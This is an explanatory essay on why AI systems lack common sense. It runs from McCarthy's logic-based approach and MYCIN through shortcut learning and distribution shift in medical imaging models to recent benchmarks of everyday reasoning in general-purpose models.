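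McCarthy asked experts in the field whether it would be right to sell MYCIN to doctors. Some had no objection as long as someone kept it up to date with new tests, drugs and bacteria. Others thought it was suitable only for experiments, because it could not detect its own limits. McCarthy suspected that this second view partly reflected programmers' habit of thinking their users are idiots, but he accepted that a program might need some common sense even in such a narrow field.

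After the lecture, an audience member suggested that a patient is safe only if at least two of the program, the doctor and the patient have common sense. McCarthy replied, in an answer printed in *Common Sense Reasoning*, that the doctor was supposed to provide the common sense and that it was unclear whether MYCIN needed its own.

Nobody tested this arrangement in practice. MYCIN's makers planned to try the program on hospital wards but never did, and they stopped developing its medical knowledge in 1978. Nobody can therefore say how often busy doctors would have caught advice like the cholera prescription.

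### Three obstacles to writing common sense down

From 1958, McCarthy argued that programs should store everyday knowledge as sentences in formal logic and deduce from them what to do. Unlike a MYCIN rule, a sentence in logic isn't tied to a particular use. This approach ran into three problems.

One reason was the qualification problem. Almost every statement about everyday life has exceptions, and nobody can list them all. *Circumscription* (McCarthy, 1980) gives the example of crossing a river in a rowing boat, which works only if the oars and rowlocks are present, unbroken and the right size for each other. However many conditions a programmer adds, someone can always think of another, so a program that had to check them all would never get to act.

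He illustrated the problem with an old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. Someone given the puzzle might suggest walking to a bridge upstream and, when told there is no bridge, suggest a helicopter and then a winged horse. After hearing the correct solution, that person might object that the boat could leak or that a sea monster could swallow it. The wording of the puzzle doesn't exclude any of this, but most people would never consider it.

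The frame problem concerns what an action leaves unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains it with two rules: painting an object gives it a new colour, and moving it gives it a new position. Suppose somebody paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. With only these two rules, a program can prove that the object is in the garden but not that it is blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour.

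The programmer can add a sentence saying that moving an object does not change its colour, and another saying that painting it does not change its position. But most actions leave most properties unchanged, so a program with *M* kinds of action and *N* properties needs almost *M* × *N* such sentences. With 100 kinds of action and 1,000 properties, it needs nearly 100,000.

The third problem was that people constantly draw conclusions they are ready to take back. In McCarthy's example, you learn that he has a car and decide to ask him for a lift. You hear that the car is being repaired, so you drop the idea. When you hear it will be ready in half an hour, you change your mind again. None of the new facts contradicts the earlier ones.

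In standard logic, a conclusion that follows from a set of facts still follows after more facts are added, a property logicians call monotonicity. This suits mathematics, where a proof should stay proved, but not everyday reasoning, which depends on defaults, or assumptions that hold unless there is a reason to think otherwise. For instance, we assume that a bird can fly unless we learn that it is a penguin or an ostrich, or that it has lost certain feathers.

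People rely on shared defaults when they talk to each other, too. McCarthy says that if you order a birdcage and the builder leaves off the top, a judge will let you refuse to pay. But if the builder includes a top and you refuse to pay the full price because your bird is a penguin and can't fly, the judge will side with the builder, since you should have mentioned that when you ordered.

### What circumscription solved

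McCarthy's solution was a method called circumscription. It lets a program assume that the only things with a certain property are those that must have it, given the known facts. If *K*(*P*) stands for the known facts about a property *P*, and *Q* is any other property that would fit the same facts, the method adds this statement:

[*K*(*Q*) and every *Q* is a *P*] implies that every *P* is a *Q*.

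This means no smaller group of things would fit the facts. Suppose the facts are that objects 1, 2 and 3 are blocks. Let *P* be "is a block" and *Q* be "is object 1, 2 or 3". *Q* fits the facts, and everything that satisfies *Q* is a block, so the program concludes that there are no other blocks. If someone later adds the fact that object 4 is a block, *Q* no longer fits the facts and the conclusion no longer follows.

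A programmer writes that a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it, and circumscribes the things that prevent it. If the facts don't imply any obstacle, the program assumes there isn't one. If someone mentions a leak, the program withdraws the assumption. The programmer can add exceptions later without rewriting the original sentence. In *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge* (1986), McCarthy extended the approach by having programs assume that things are as normal as the facts allow, and applied it to the frame problem.

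Simple uses of defaults could fail to rule out absurd conclusions. In 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott described what became known as the Yale shooting problem. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at a person. If things normally stay as they are, the gun should still be loaded after the wait, and the victim should die. But a simple use of defaults also allowed a version in which the gun somehow became unloaded during the wait and the victim survived. In each version, something changed that would normally have stayed the same, so the logic did not favour the sensible one. Researchers later found ways to avoid this, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the frame problem in logic is more or less solved.

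McCarthy noted that circumscription's conclusions are correct only if the program has taken all the relevant facts into account. The program also needs separate guidance, specific to each subject, on when to make assumptions by circumscription and when to withdraw them. The results also depend on the programmer's choice of terms. For example, the program can make different assumptions about a pile of blocks if the programmer describes it by which block is on which instead of by the blocks' heights.

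Relevant facts matter most in a case like cholera. A program might contain the sentence "tetracycline cures cholera unless something prevents it" but no information about fluid loss. Using circumscription, it would assume that nothing prevents the cure and make the same mistake as MYCIN.

Even a program that has the relevant facts must pick them out from everything else it has stored. The encyclopedia gives the example of a robot that takes a cup from a cupboard. The teapot stays where it was, but a spoon inside the cup moves with it. A robot with a vast store of facts can't check every one each time it moves. Which facts matter also depends on the robot's task. If it is making tea, it matters that it can now fill the cup, but if it is cleaning, it matters that the shelf underneath is clear. Some philosophers regard this wider version of the frame problem as a serious obstacle to any program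 that reasons from stored sentences.

### Cyc

Logic provided ways to reason with everyday knowledge, but somebody still had to supply the knowledge. The largest attempt to supply it by hand was Cyc, which Doug Lenat started in 1984 as a ten-year project. The original plan was to write down the contents of 400 articles from a one-volume encyclopedia, along with everything a reader would already need to know to understand them.

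Cyc had been running for three decades when Davis and Marcus reviewed it in 2015. A version available to researchers contained 500,000 concepts and 5 million facts. A smaller public version had about 2 million facts, most of which simply placed things in categories, as in "a dog is a mammal". Other researchers had used Cyc to improve web searches, answer questions and analyse intelligence.

Outsiders could not easily tell how much common sense Cyc had, because its developers had published little, with very few examples of everyday reasoning, and no systematic evaluation was publicly available. The developers seemed to have soon dropped the goal of covering the 400 articles. One group that tried to use the research version found it badly organised, with more than 20,000 sections nested up to 50 levels deep. Davis and Marcus concluded that Cyc had influenced AI research much less than simpler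 resources such as Wikipedia had. But without an evaluation, they could not say whether it had failed or had solved part of the problem without anyone else noticing.

Collecting facts from large numbers of volunteers was cheaper but produced muddled results. In part of ConceptNet, one such collection, "cook" meant a person in one place and an activity in another, and both cooks and cakes were listed as useful for satisfying hunger. Davis and Marcus imagined a robot that used this information while trying to help and cooked a person for food.

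### Why progress was slow

Davis and Marcus gave several reasons for the slow progress up to 2015, including the long tail of rare situations and the fact that researchers had barely begun to analyse many areas of everyday knowledge. In *Logical Formalizations of Commonsense Reasoning* (Davis, 2017), Davis discussed roughly what a seven-year-old knows. He judged that the problem of representing this knowledge was close to solved only for time. Much remained unknown about space, physical objects and people's thoughts, and very little work existed on biology or social institutions.

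Situations that people understand at once can also have a complicated logical structure. In the film *The Godfather*, Hagen has the severed head of Woltz's horse placed in Woltz's bed. The audience understands that Hagen expects Woltz to realise who was responsible, and wants him to realise that Hagen could just as easily have him killed if he refuses to cooperate. Researchers could represent what poker players know about each other's cards, but they had no workable way to represent a chain of intentions like this one.

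It was also unclear how general each piece of knowledge should be, because programmers would need endless narrow rules, but broad rules would often be wrong. A rule about pushing sharp things into other things would cover the pin and the carrot, but it was unclear whether it should also cover a spade in soil or a finger pushed through a knitted mitten. A pin also makes a hole in water, but the hole fills immediately.

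Researchers had theories for several kinds of uncertain reasoning, including reasoning from default assumptions, probabilities and similar cases. People switch between these effortlessly, but nobody knew how to combine them in a program that worked across everyday situations.

The final reason was financial. Software companies prefer projects that pay off at every stage, but giving a program common sense pays off only when most of the work is finished. A program with a little common sense is not much more useful than one with none, because it still fails in most of the situations its makers left out. Many developers turned instead to systems that learn from examples, which also have trouble with unfamiliar cases.

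### Programs that need no common sense

McCarthy said that many useful programs worked without common sense, including the chess programs of the time and programs that only perform calculations. The rules of chess settle which moves are possible, so a chess program doesn't have to allow for circumstances the rules leave out.

MYCIN's makers described the kinds of problem that suited their method. The program should choose from a fixed list of answers, using a limited vocabulary that covers everything relevant to the task. The problem should involve a single set of facts, without constant monitoring, and be narrow enough for people to write down the necessary knowledge in a reasonable time. Meningitis fitted this description fairly well, but cholera doesn't when a patient is losing fluid by the hour, because the right treatment depends on how the illness develops.

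As late as 2017, Davis observed that most successful AI applications avoided common-sense knowledge altogether. This was often sensible, but people had to make sure the programs were used only for suitable cases. Even simple arithmetic can do great harm when applied to unsuitable cases, as it did in Robodebt, an Australian government scheme for recovering welfare payments.

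## Why do systems that learn from data fail on unfamiliar cases?

Many rules usually fit the same training examples, and the one a model learns may fail on other kinds of cases. In a large model, that rule consists of millions of numbers, so nobody can simply read it the way MYCIN's makers could read their system's rules.

### What training minimises

A model *f* takes the recorded facts *x* about a case and produces an answer *f*(*x*). A loss function *L* measures how bad that answer is when the correct one is *y*. In the simplest version, the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model to make the average loss over the *n* training examples as small as possible:

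(1/*n*) × [*L*(*f*(*x*₁), *y*₁) + *L*(*f*(*x*₂), *y*₂) + … + *L*(*f*(*x*ₙ), *y*ₙ)].

To check that the model has not merely memorised these examples, developers set others aside at random before training and test the model on them afterwards. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe a good result as a guarantee about average performance on future cases from the training distribution, *P*. In symbols, the guarantee concerns

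*R*(*f*) = E[*L*(*f*(*x*), *y*)], for cases drawn from *P*,

where E stands for the expected value, or long-run average. It does not extend to cases drawn from a different distribution, *Q*.

The cases can be divided into groups. If group *k* makes up a share *p*ₖ of the training distribution and the model is wrong about a fraction *r*ₖ of that group, the overall error is *p*₁*r*₁ + *p*₂*r*₂ + …. When the model is in use, the shares change to *q*ₖ. Suppose, as before, that 0.2% of the bank's applicants are on parental leave and its model is wrong about all of them. If it is also wrong about 10% of the others, its overall error is 10.18%. If a new law raises the share on leave to 15%, the error rises to 23.5%, although the model has not changed. A group that is missing from the training data has a share of zero, so the model could be wrong about every member without affecting the training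 or test results.

The correct answers can change too. If the government started replacing the wages of people who lose their jobs, a fall in income would become a weaker sign of default, even if the applicants looked the same on paper.

### Shortcuts

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a small neural network (a model built from layers of simple calculations) to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes around, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to tell them apart by their positions.

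At least three rules would have worked on the training pictures: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A person would choose shape, but nothing in the pictures favours it. The network's design affects which rule it learns. A common type of image network looks for the same patterns everywhere in a picture, so it could not have used position. The usual loss functions also encourage a network to stop learning once it has found one simple rule that works.

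Networks can take similar shortcuts with photographs. Networks that recognised cows on grass failed to recognise a cow on a beach, and one labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. Many networks rely on surface texture, so they classify a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant.

In training data, a shortcut can predict the right answer more often than the real evidence does. Suppose a hospital trains a model to detect a lung disease from X-rays, half of them from patients who have it. Staff usually scan the sicker patients with a machine that leaves a small mark in the corner of the image, so the presence or absence of the mark matches the diagnosis in 95% of the images. A faint shadow on the lung is a true sign of the disease and gives the right answer 90% of the time, at this hospital and everywhere else.

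On 1,000 training images, a rule based on the mark makes 50 errors and a rule based on the shadow makes 100, so training selects the mark. If the two rules make their errors independently, they disagree on 140 images, and the mark is right on about 95 of those and the shadow on about 45. The most accurate way to combine them is therefore to follow the mark every time, which gives the same answers as using the mark alone.

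At a second hospital, staff use the two machines regardless of how ill the patient is, so the mark is uninformative and the model's accuracy falls to 50%, the same as tossing a coin. The shadow rule would still have been right 90% of the time, but it would have scored lower than the mark on the first hospital's test, so the developers would have rejected it.

### Pneumonia at three institutions

*Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar problem in real X-rays. The study used 158,323 chest images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. It measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia than to one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and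 a perfect model scores 1.

A network trained to detect pneumonia in images from the NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from both, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. Even the 0.931 was misleading, because the AUC was only 0.733 on the NIH images alone and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone. The combined figure was higher because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. Ranking patients only by institution would have given an AUC of 0.861.

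A separate network correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of the X-rays from those two institutions. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the source.

To test whether networks exploit such differences, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two institutions. The overall pneumonia rate was always 5%.

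| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% and 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% and 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the differences between the institutions grew, the networks did better on familiar sources and worse in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of its patients had pneumonia. Networks trained on either institution alone did about as well in Indiana as at that institution, so transfer did not always reduce performance.

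A model can have the same problem even in the hospital where it was trained. Mount Sinai's inpatient wards and emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could tell their images apart every time. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so a model could have used the scanner as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia there too.

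### Records of past decisions

A pattern can be accurate and hold everywhere and still lead to bad decisions. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. One of the programs learned from the records that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

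In the records, asthmatic patients with pneumonia did die less often than other patients, because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment was very effective. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher. A hospital that followed the program's rule could have sent these patients home.

The records showed how often patients died after receiving the care doctors normally gave them, but the researchers needed to know what would happen if doctors did not admit them. Testing the model on more patients from the same records could not reveal the mistake, because the asthmatic patients among them had also received intensive care. Caruana (2022) later said such a model was good for health insurers, who want to predict what happens under normal care, but needed repair before doctors used it to choose treatments.

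The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one set of patients their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted facts. The team still chose logistic regression for use with patients. The regression model had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but a person could find the weight for asthma and change it. The researchers knew ways to correct the networks for asthma too, but they worried that the networks might contain similar mistakes nobody had thought of, perhaps about pregnant women, who may also receive especially intensive treatment.

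Caruana and colleagues later trained a more flexible but still readable model on records of 14,199 patients from the same project, and it was slightly more accurate than the other methods they compared. It reproduced the asthma pattern and also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more intensive care. Someone with medical knowledge still had to notice that the patterns were odd.

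### Models that are equal only on the test

In the scanner example, the mark is more accurate than the shadow during training, so every training run should produce the same flaw. If both were right 90% of the time, relying on either would give the same average error, and an arbitrary detail of the training could determine which one the model used. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out examples. These models can behave very differently elsewhere.

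They give the example of forecasting an epidemic. At the start, the number of infected people grows at a rate of *β* − 1/*D*, where *β* is the number of people each infected person infects per day and *D* is the number of days a person stays infectious. The growth rate is 0.2 per day if *β* is 0.3 and *D* is 10, and also if *β* is 0.7 and *D* is 2. Early case counts fit both pairs of values equally well. But in the standard epidemic model, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair and less than 5% with the second.

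The researchers then trained 50 image-recognition networks in the same way, changing only the random numbers used in training. On ordinary test photographs, the networks averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of only 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Scores on the ordinary photographs were little help in predicting which networks would do better on the pixelated ones.

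They found the same problem in a system for detecting eye disease caused by diabetes. The performance of ten identically trained versions varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. If a hospital's supplier retrains a model, the new version may therefore perform differently on images from the hospital's camera, even if its test score is the same.

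### Confidence on unfamiliar inputs

Many models report a probability with each answer, but training doesn't ensure that this probability is low when a case is unfamiliar, so users can't rely on it as a warning. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that one common type of neural network almost always gives high probabilities on inputs far from its training data.

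These networks use units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. As a result, the network's output follows straight lines, with bends where units switch on or off. If someone keeps changing an input in one direction, it eventually passes the last bend. With two possible answers, the gap between their scores is then *at* + *b*, where *t* is the distance travelled and *a* and *b* are fixed numbers. The network turns the gap into a probability with the formula

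1 / (1 + e^−(*at* + *b*)).

If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, the probability is 73% at a distance of 1, 99.3% at a distance of 5 and 99.995% at a distance of 10. This growing certainty comes from extending a straight line, and no data support it.

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that pixels have minimum and maximum values, so an image can't be infinitely far from the training data. Networks can still be very confident about strange images. For example, Geirhos and colleagues show an abstract pattern that standard networks confidently label a guitar.

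Researchers have partial remedies. Hein and colleagues developed a training method that lowers confidence on images far from the training data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds a category to a network's possible answers and proves that this prevents confidence in the original categories from rising without limit.

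But the parental-leave applicant is not far from the training data in this sense, because a halved income and a few debts are ordinary figures. The second hospital's X-rays may look ordinary too. A model that used both the mark and the shadow, with probabilities fitted to the first hospital, would report 99% confidence whenever they agreed, but at the second hospital it would be right in about 90% of those cases. When they disagreed, it would report 68% confidence and be right there only 10% of the time.

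Another approach is to train several models and check whether they agree. In the experiment with 50 networks, D'Amour and colleagues found that pairs disagreed on 24.5% of ordinary photographs but on 50.9% of photographs of the same kinds of object in unusual settings. Checking for disagreement can therefore give a useful warning, but not when all the models have learned the same shortcut.

### How much has broader training data helped?

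In 2020 Geirhos and colleagues judged that adding data rarely removed shortcuts. Cows spend most of their time on grass, so a larger collection of photographs will usually contain the same pattern. Since then, developers have had some success training much larger models on images from many more places.

Models trained on data from a single source still perform badly on data from other sources. *NeuroPlast* (2026) tested a model trained on chest X-rays of children in Guangzhou, China. The model's accuracy fell from 97.9% to 79.5% on images from Qatar and Bangladesh, mostly because it classified healthy lungs as having pneumonia. A skin-cancer model trained on images from Vienna detected 45.2% of melanomas in the Vienna images and 18.6% in images from Barcelona.

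A newer approach is to train a foundation model, a large model that learns general features from a broad collection of data, and then adapt it to particular tasks. In *Advancing human-centric AI for robust X-ray analysis through holistic self-supervised learning*, Moutakanni, Bojanowski and colleagues (2026) trained one called RayDINO on 840,000 chest X-rays from the United States and Spain, without their diagnoses. They added a small classifier, trained it on American images with diagnoses, and tested it on 40,967 images from Brazil.

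RayDINO's AUC in Brazil was 0.783 or 0.789, depending on which American collection was used for the classifier. The best competing models reached 0.758 and 0.767. On new images from the same American collections, RayDINO had scored 0.883 and 0.818, so its AUC still fell by about 0.10 and 0.03 in Brazil. The comparisons with competing models can't isolate the effect of the data, because RayDINO also has more parameters and learns by a different method.

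Progress has been similar with microscope images of tissue, which vary with each laboratory's stains and scanners. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarises tests by Kömen and colleagues of 20 foundation models for such images. Models with more training data tended to be more robust to differences between medical centres (correlation 0.692), but none was fully robust. In an earlier test of ten models, *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) traced errors in identifying cancers to images of other tissue from the same centre.

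*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out that a model's internal features can reveal which hospital an image came from without the model relying on that information. The review describes an experiment that removed most of the hospital information from one model's features. The AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for detecting disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961.

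The variety of the training data seems to matter more than its size, but only the right kind of variety helps. *BioVFM-21M* (2025) found that using 100 times as many medical images raised the average AUC by only 0.2%, whereas adding more types of imaging raised it by 0.97%. In the scanner example, a million more images from the first hospital may not help, because the mark would still be 95% accurate and the shadow 90%. If a share *s* of the training images came from hospitals where the mark was uninformative, the mark's accuracy would be 0.95(1 − *s*) + 0.5*s*, which falls below 90% once *s* exceeds one ninth. This assumes that the model can't tell the hospitals apart. If it can, as in Zech and colleagues' study, it could learn to use the mark at one hospital and the shadow at the others, and its training wouldn't determine what it did at a new one.

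Other results give less support for varying the training data. *Samples, Sources, Space* (2026) trained models on small patches from images of human brains. When the number of patches stayed the same, taking them from 18 brains was not detectably better than taking them from one. The models still did much better on brains used in training than on new ones.

Models also do better at hospitals whose data they were trained on. According to *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (2025), further training a model on as few as 30,000 X-rays from one medical centre can make it outperform publicly available general models there. But adapting a model to one kind of hospital can make it worse at another. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (2025), a study of seven hospitals, found that further training on data from community hospitals steadily reduced performance at academic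 ones.

### A wider range without a marked edge

Broader training data make some unfamiliar cases familiar, and training then includes the model's errors on them. But training still minimises the average error over the cases in the data. The formula for that average does not indicate where the data end, and the model gives the same kind of answer for cases inside and outside the data.

The boundary between familiar and unfamiliar cases can also become harder to describe as the training data broadens. If a model learned from adults scanned on two machines between certain years, a hospital can check whether a new patient fits that description. Nobody can easily list what is missing from data drawn from hundreds of sources, and this is even more true for general-purpose models. Failures also become rarer, so users have fewer chances to learn where they occur.

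Models can also fail on cases from familiar sources. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (2025) tested 41 models for outlining brain tumours at 32 institutions on six continents. Most models did well at most institutions, but the top-ranked one failed on some cases even at institutions that had supplied training data.

An organisation can check for a distribution shift by training a second model to tell old cases from new ones. If that model succeeds, the cases differ in some way, but the difference may be harmless. Zech and colleagues' network recognised 95.6% of the Indiana images as coming from Indiana, yet the model trained with equal pneumonia rates did about as well on those images as on images from familiar sources.

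### People also fail outside their experience

People and animals, like machines, can learn the wrong lesson from a narrow set of cases. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by telling apart subtle shades of colour. Rats have poor colour vision, and these were using the smell of the paint. A student who memorises a history chapter may do better on a multiple-choice exam than one who understands it, but then struggle when the questions change. The fire commander who is equally sure in an ordinary house and a damaged skyscraper has a similar problem.

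People recognise objects faster where they expect to see them, but an unexpected background affects their answers much less than it affects those of the networks Geirhos and colleagues discuss. People can also use knowledge from outside the examples. The researchers on the pneumonia project rejected the asthma rule, even though the records supported it, because they knew asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

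This advantage is easy to overstate. The researchers noticed the asthma rule because one program had printed it in readable form and it was obviously strange. A doctor who saw only each patient's risk score would have had much less evidence of the problem. Doctors who move to a new hospital may also bring habits that suited their old patients better. A hospital choosing between a model and its doctors would therefore need to compare them on its own patients, including the unusual ones.

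## How much common sense do today's general-purpose models have?

MYCIN and the X-ray networks each did one kind of job, and they failed on cases their makers had left out. General-purpose models can do far more kinds of work, and the best of them now answer most everyday questions correctly, though less reliably than their success with hard problems would suggest. They also make more mistakes when an answer depends on a picture, and they are weaker at open-ended work that calls for judgement than at programming.

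### How broad the models are

In November 2026, Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to *AI #196*, a newsletter by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

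Progress in software has been similar. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report from the testing organisation METR, measures it by "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, in hours of a skilled person's work. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. By November 2026 it was up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and it was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

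The best models can also work out what to do in unfamiliar surroundings. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by the AI-testing organisation ARC Prize, puts a model in a series of interactive environments. The model has to explore each one, work out how it behaves and what the goal is, and plan a way to reach it. GPT-6.2 scored 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.7%. Several cheaper or smaller models released the same autumn scored less than 6%, including Claude Haiku 5.5 with 2.8%. An organisation that buys a small model after reading about the leading ones may therefore get one that is much worse at handling unfamiliar situations.

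These results show that the leading models are not narrow, but they don't show whether the models have common sense. Mathematics and programming are unusual in that a computer can check the answers. As Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains, developers can train a model by letting it try such problems and rewarding it when it succeeds. This is much harder when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, and nobody has a program that checks whether everyday advice is sensible.

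### The Winograd schemas

For much of the 2010s, the best-known test of machine common sense was the Winograd schema, a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun. In one example, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big. People know at once that "it" is the trophy, and that "it" would be the suitcase if the last word were "small". The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the test in 2011 and developed it with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern. The two versions have the same grammar, so the three hoped that a program would need to know something about objects and containers to get both right.

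By 2019 a language model could answer about 90% of the original collection correctly. Researchers had trained it on a very large amount of ordinary text, then on tens of thousands of sentences similar to those in the test. Nobody had programmed it with rules about how containers work. Either the model had picked up the relevant knowledge from text, or a program could pass the test without it. Researchers could not tell which from the scores, and the test stopped being useful for measuring progress.

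Models kept getting a few of the sentences wrong. In one, somebody can't find a spoon and stirs their coffee with a pen, which is a bad idea because "it" gets full of ink. In early 2025 most leading models still answered that "it" was the pen, not the coffee. But when researchers checked the old, easy benchmarks by hand, they found that on most of them more than half of the models' apparent failures came from wrong or ambiguous answer keys.

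### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether leading models can answer easy questions every time. The researchers, who work at Google, started with AI mistakes that people had shared widely on social media. They sorted these mistakes by the ability involved, such as counting objects or following a formatting instruction, and wrote new questions for each ability.

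A new question had to meet three requirements. It had to test a single ability, so that a wrong answer would identify the weakness. At least one of five models available in spring 2026 had to get it wrong at least once in four attempts. Reviewers also had to agree that it was easy to explain and solvable without special knowledge, and that a failure by a leading model would look absurd. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

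The finished exam has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes each family as an original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers each of the four prompts correctly on all four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers.

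Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five answered 96–98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt but got credit for only 85.8% of families on average. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on single attempts and 92.4% on families. Claude Fable 5.2 got credit for 73.7% of families and the weakest model for 18.6%.

The family score combines two kinds of stability, which *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) separates using ideas from psychological testing. The first is whether a model gives the same answer when given the same prompt again. The second is whether its answer stays the same after changes that shouldn't matter, such as a different name or a reordered sentence. A company that tests a model by repeating a fixed list of prompts measures only the first kind, although its customers will each word their questions differently.

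The exam is a poor estimate of how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that a model had already got wrong. To check that people could do them, they required at least three of four human raters to answer each original question correctly. Even so, according to Faisal, the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, which is below the best models' single-attempt scores. The 90.8% can't be compared with the 85.8%, which covers 16 attempts.

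The exam also tests little common sense as we use the term here. Only 16 of the 544 prompts test what Kelly and colleagues call commonsense and physical reasoning, and another eight test cause and effect. Others ask the model to manipulate symbols by a rule or follow an awkward instruction about format. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that 316 prompts include an image. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, but we would not usually say that someone who miscounts mugs in a photograph lacks common sense.

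### What 99% accuracy means over many attempts

A small error rate matters more when every answer has to be right. If a model answers correctly with probability *p* on each attempt and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets 16 answers right in a row is *p*¹⁶.

| Accuracy on one attempt | Chance of 16 correct answers, if errors are independent |
|---|---|
| 96% | 52% |
| 97.8% | 70% |
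| 99% | 85% |
| 99.5% | 92% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

On this calculation, a model with GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy of 97.8% should get about 70% of the families right, but it got 92.4%. The assumption that errors are independent must therefore be wrong. The model gets most families right every time and makes most of its mistakes on a few.

Suppose a model never fails on 90 families out of 100 and is right 78% of the time on the other ten. Its overall accuracy is again 97.8%. It gets credit for the 90 families, but its chance of 16 correct answers on any one of the other ten is 0.78¹⁶, or about 2%. Its family score is therefore about 90%, close to the real one. In general, if *p*ᵢ is the accuracy on family *i*, the score is the average of *p*ᵢ¹⁶ over all the families. This is never lower than the average accuracy raised to the 16th power, and the two are equal only when all the families are equally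 hard.

Clustering helps users whose questions all come from the 90 safe families and hurts those whose work consists of the other ten, but users can't tell from the 97.8% which group they are in. Clustering also affects a common remedy, asking the model several times and taking the most frequent answer. This works well for a question the model gets right 78% of the time. If the model is right only 20% of the time, the most frequent answer will usually be wrong, and the agreement between attempts may make it look more trustworthy.

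### Should you walk to return a rental car?

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tests common sense more directly. In one question, someone has to return a rental car to an agency just across the street and asks whether to walk or drive. The answer is to drive, because the car has to get there too. In another, someone whose internet connection is down asks whether to search online for a solution or phone the provider.

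The benchmark, from March 2026, has 100 questions in 20 categories. Each category has a trap, an answer that would be right in most similar-sounding situations. For example, walking is usually the sensible way to cross a street, and searching online is usually a good way to find out how to fix a fault. A model that has learned these associations has something like the shortcuts that image networks learn.

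Tang tested eight Claude and GPT models. Claude Opus 4.6 did best when it could reason at length before answering, with 80.3% of its answers correct. For 74% of the questions, it was right on every attempt. GPT-4o, a much older model, was right 39.7% of the time and failed every question in the rental-car category. The eight models averaged 40% in that category but 95% on questions about growth, such as a quantity that keeps doubling. Tang suggests that their training data contained many classic examples of growth questions.

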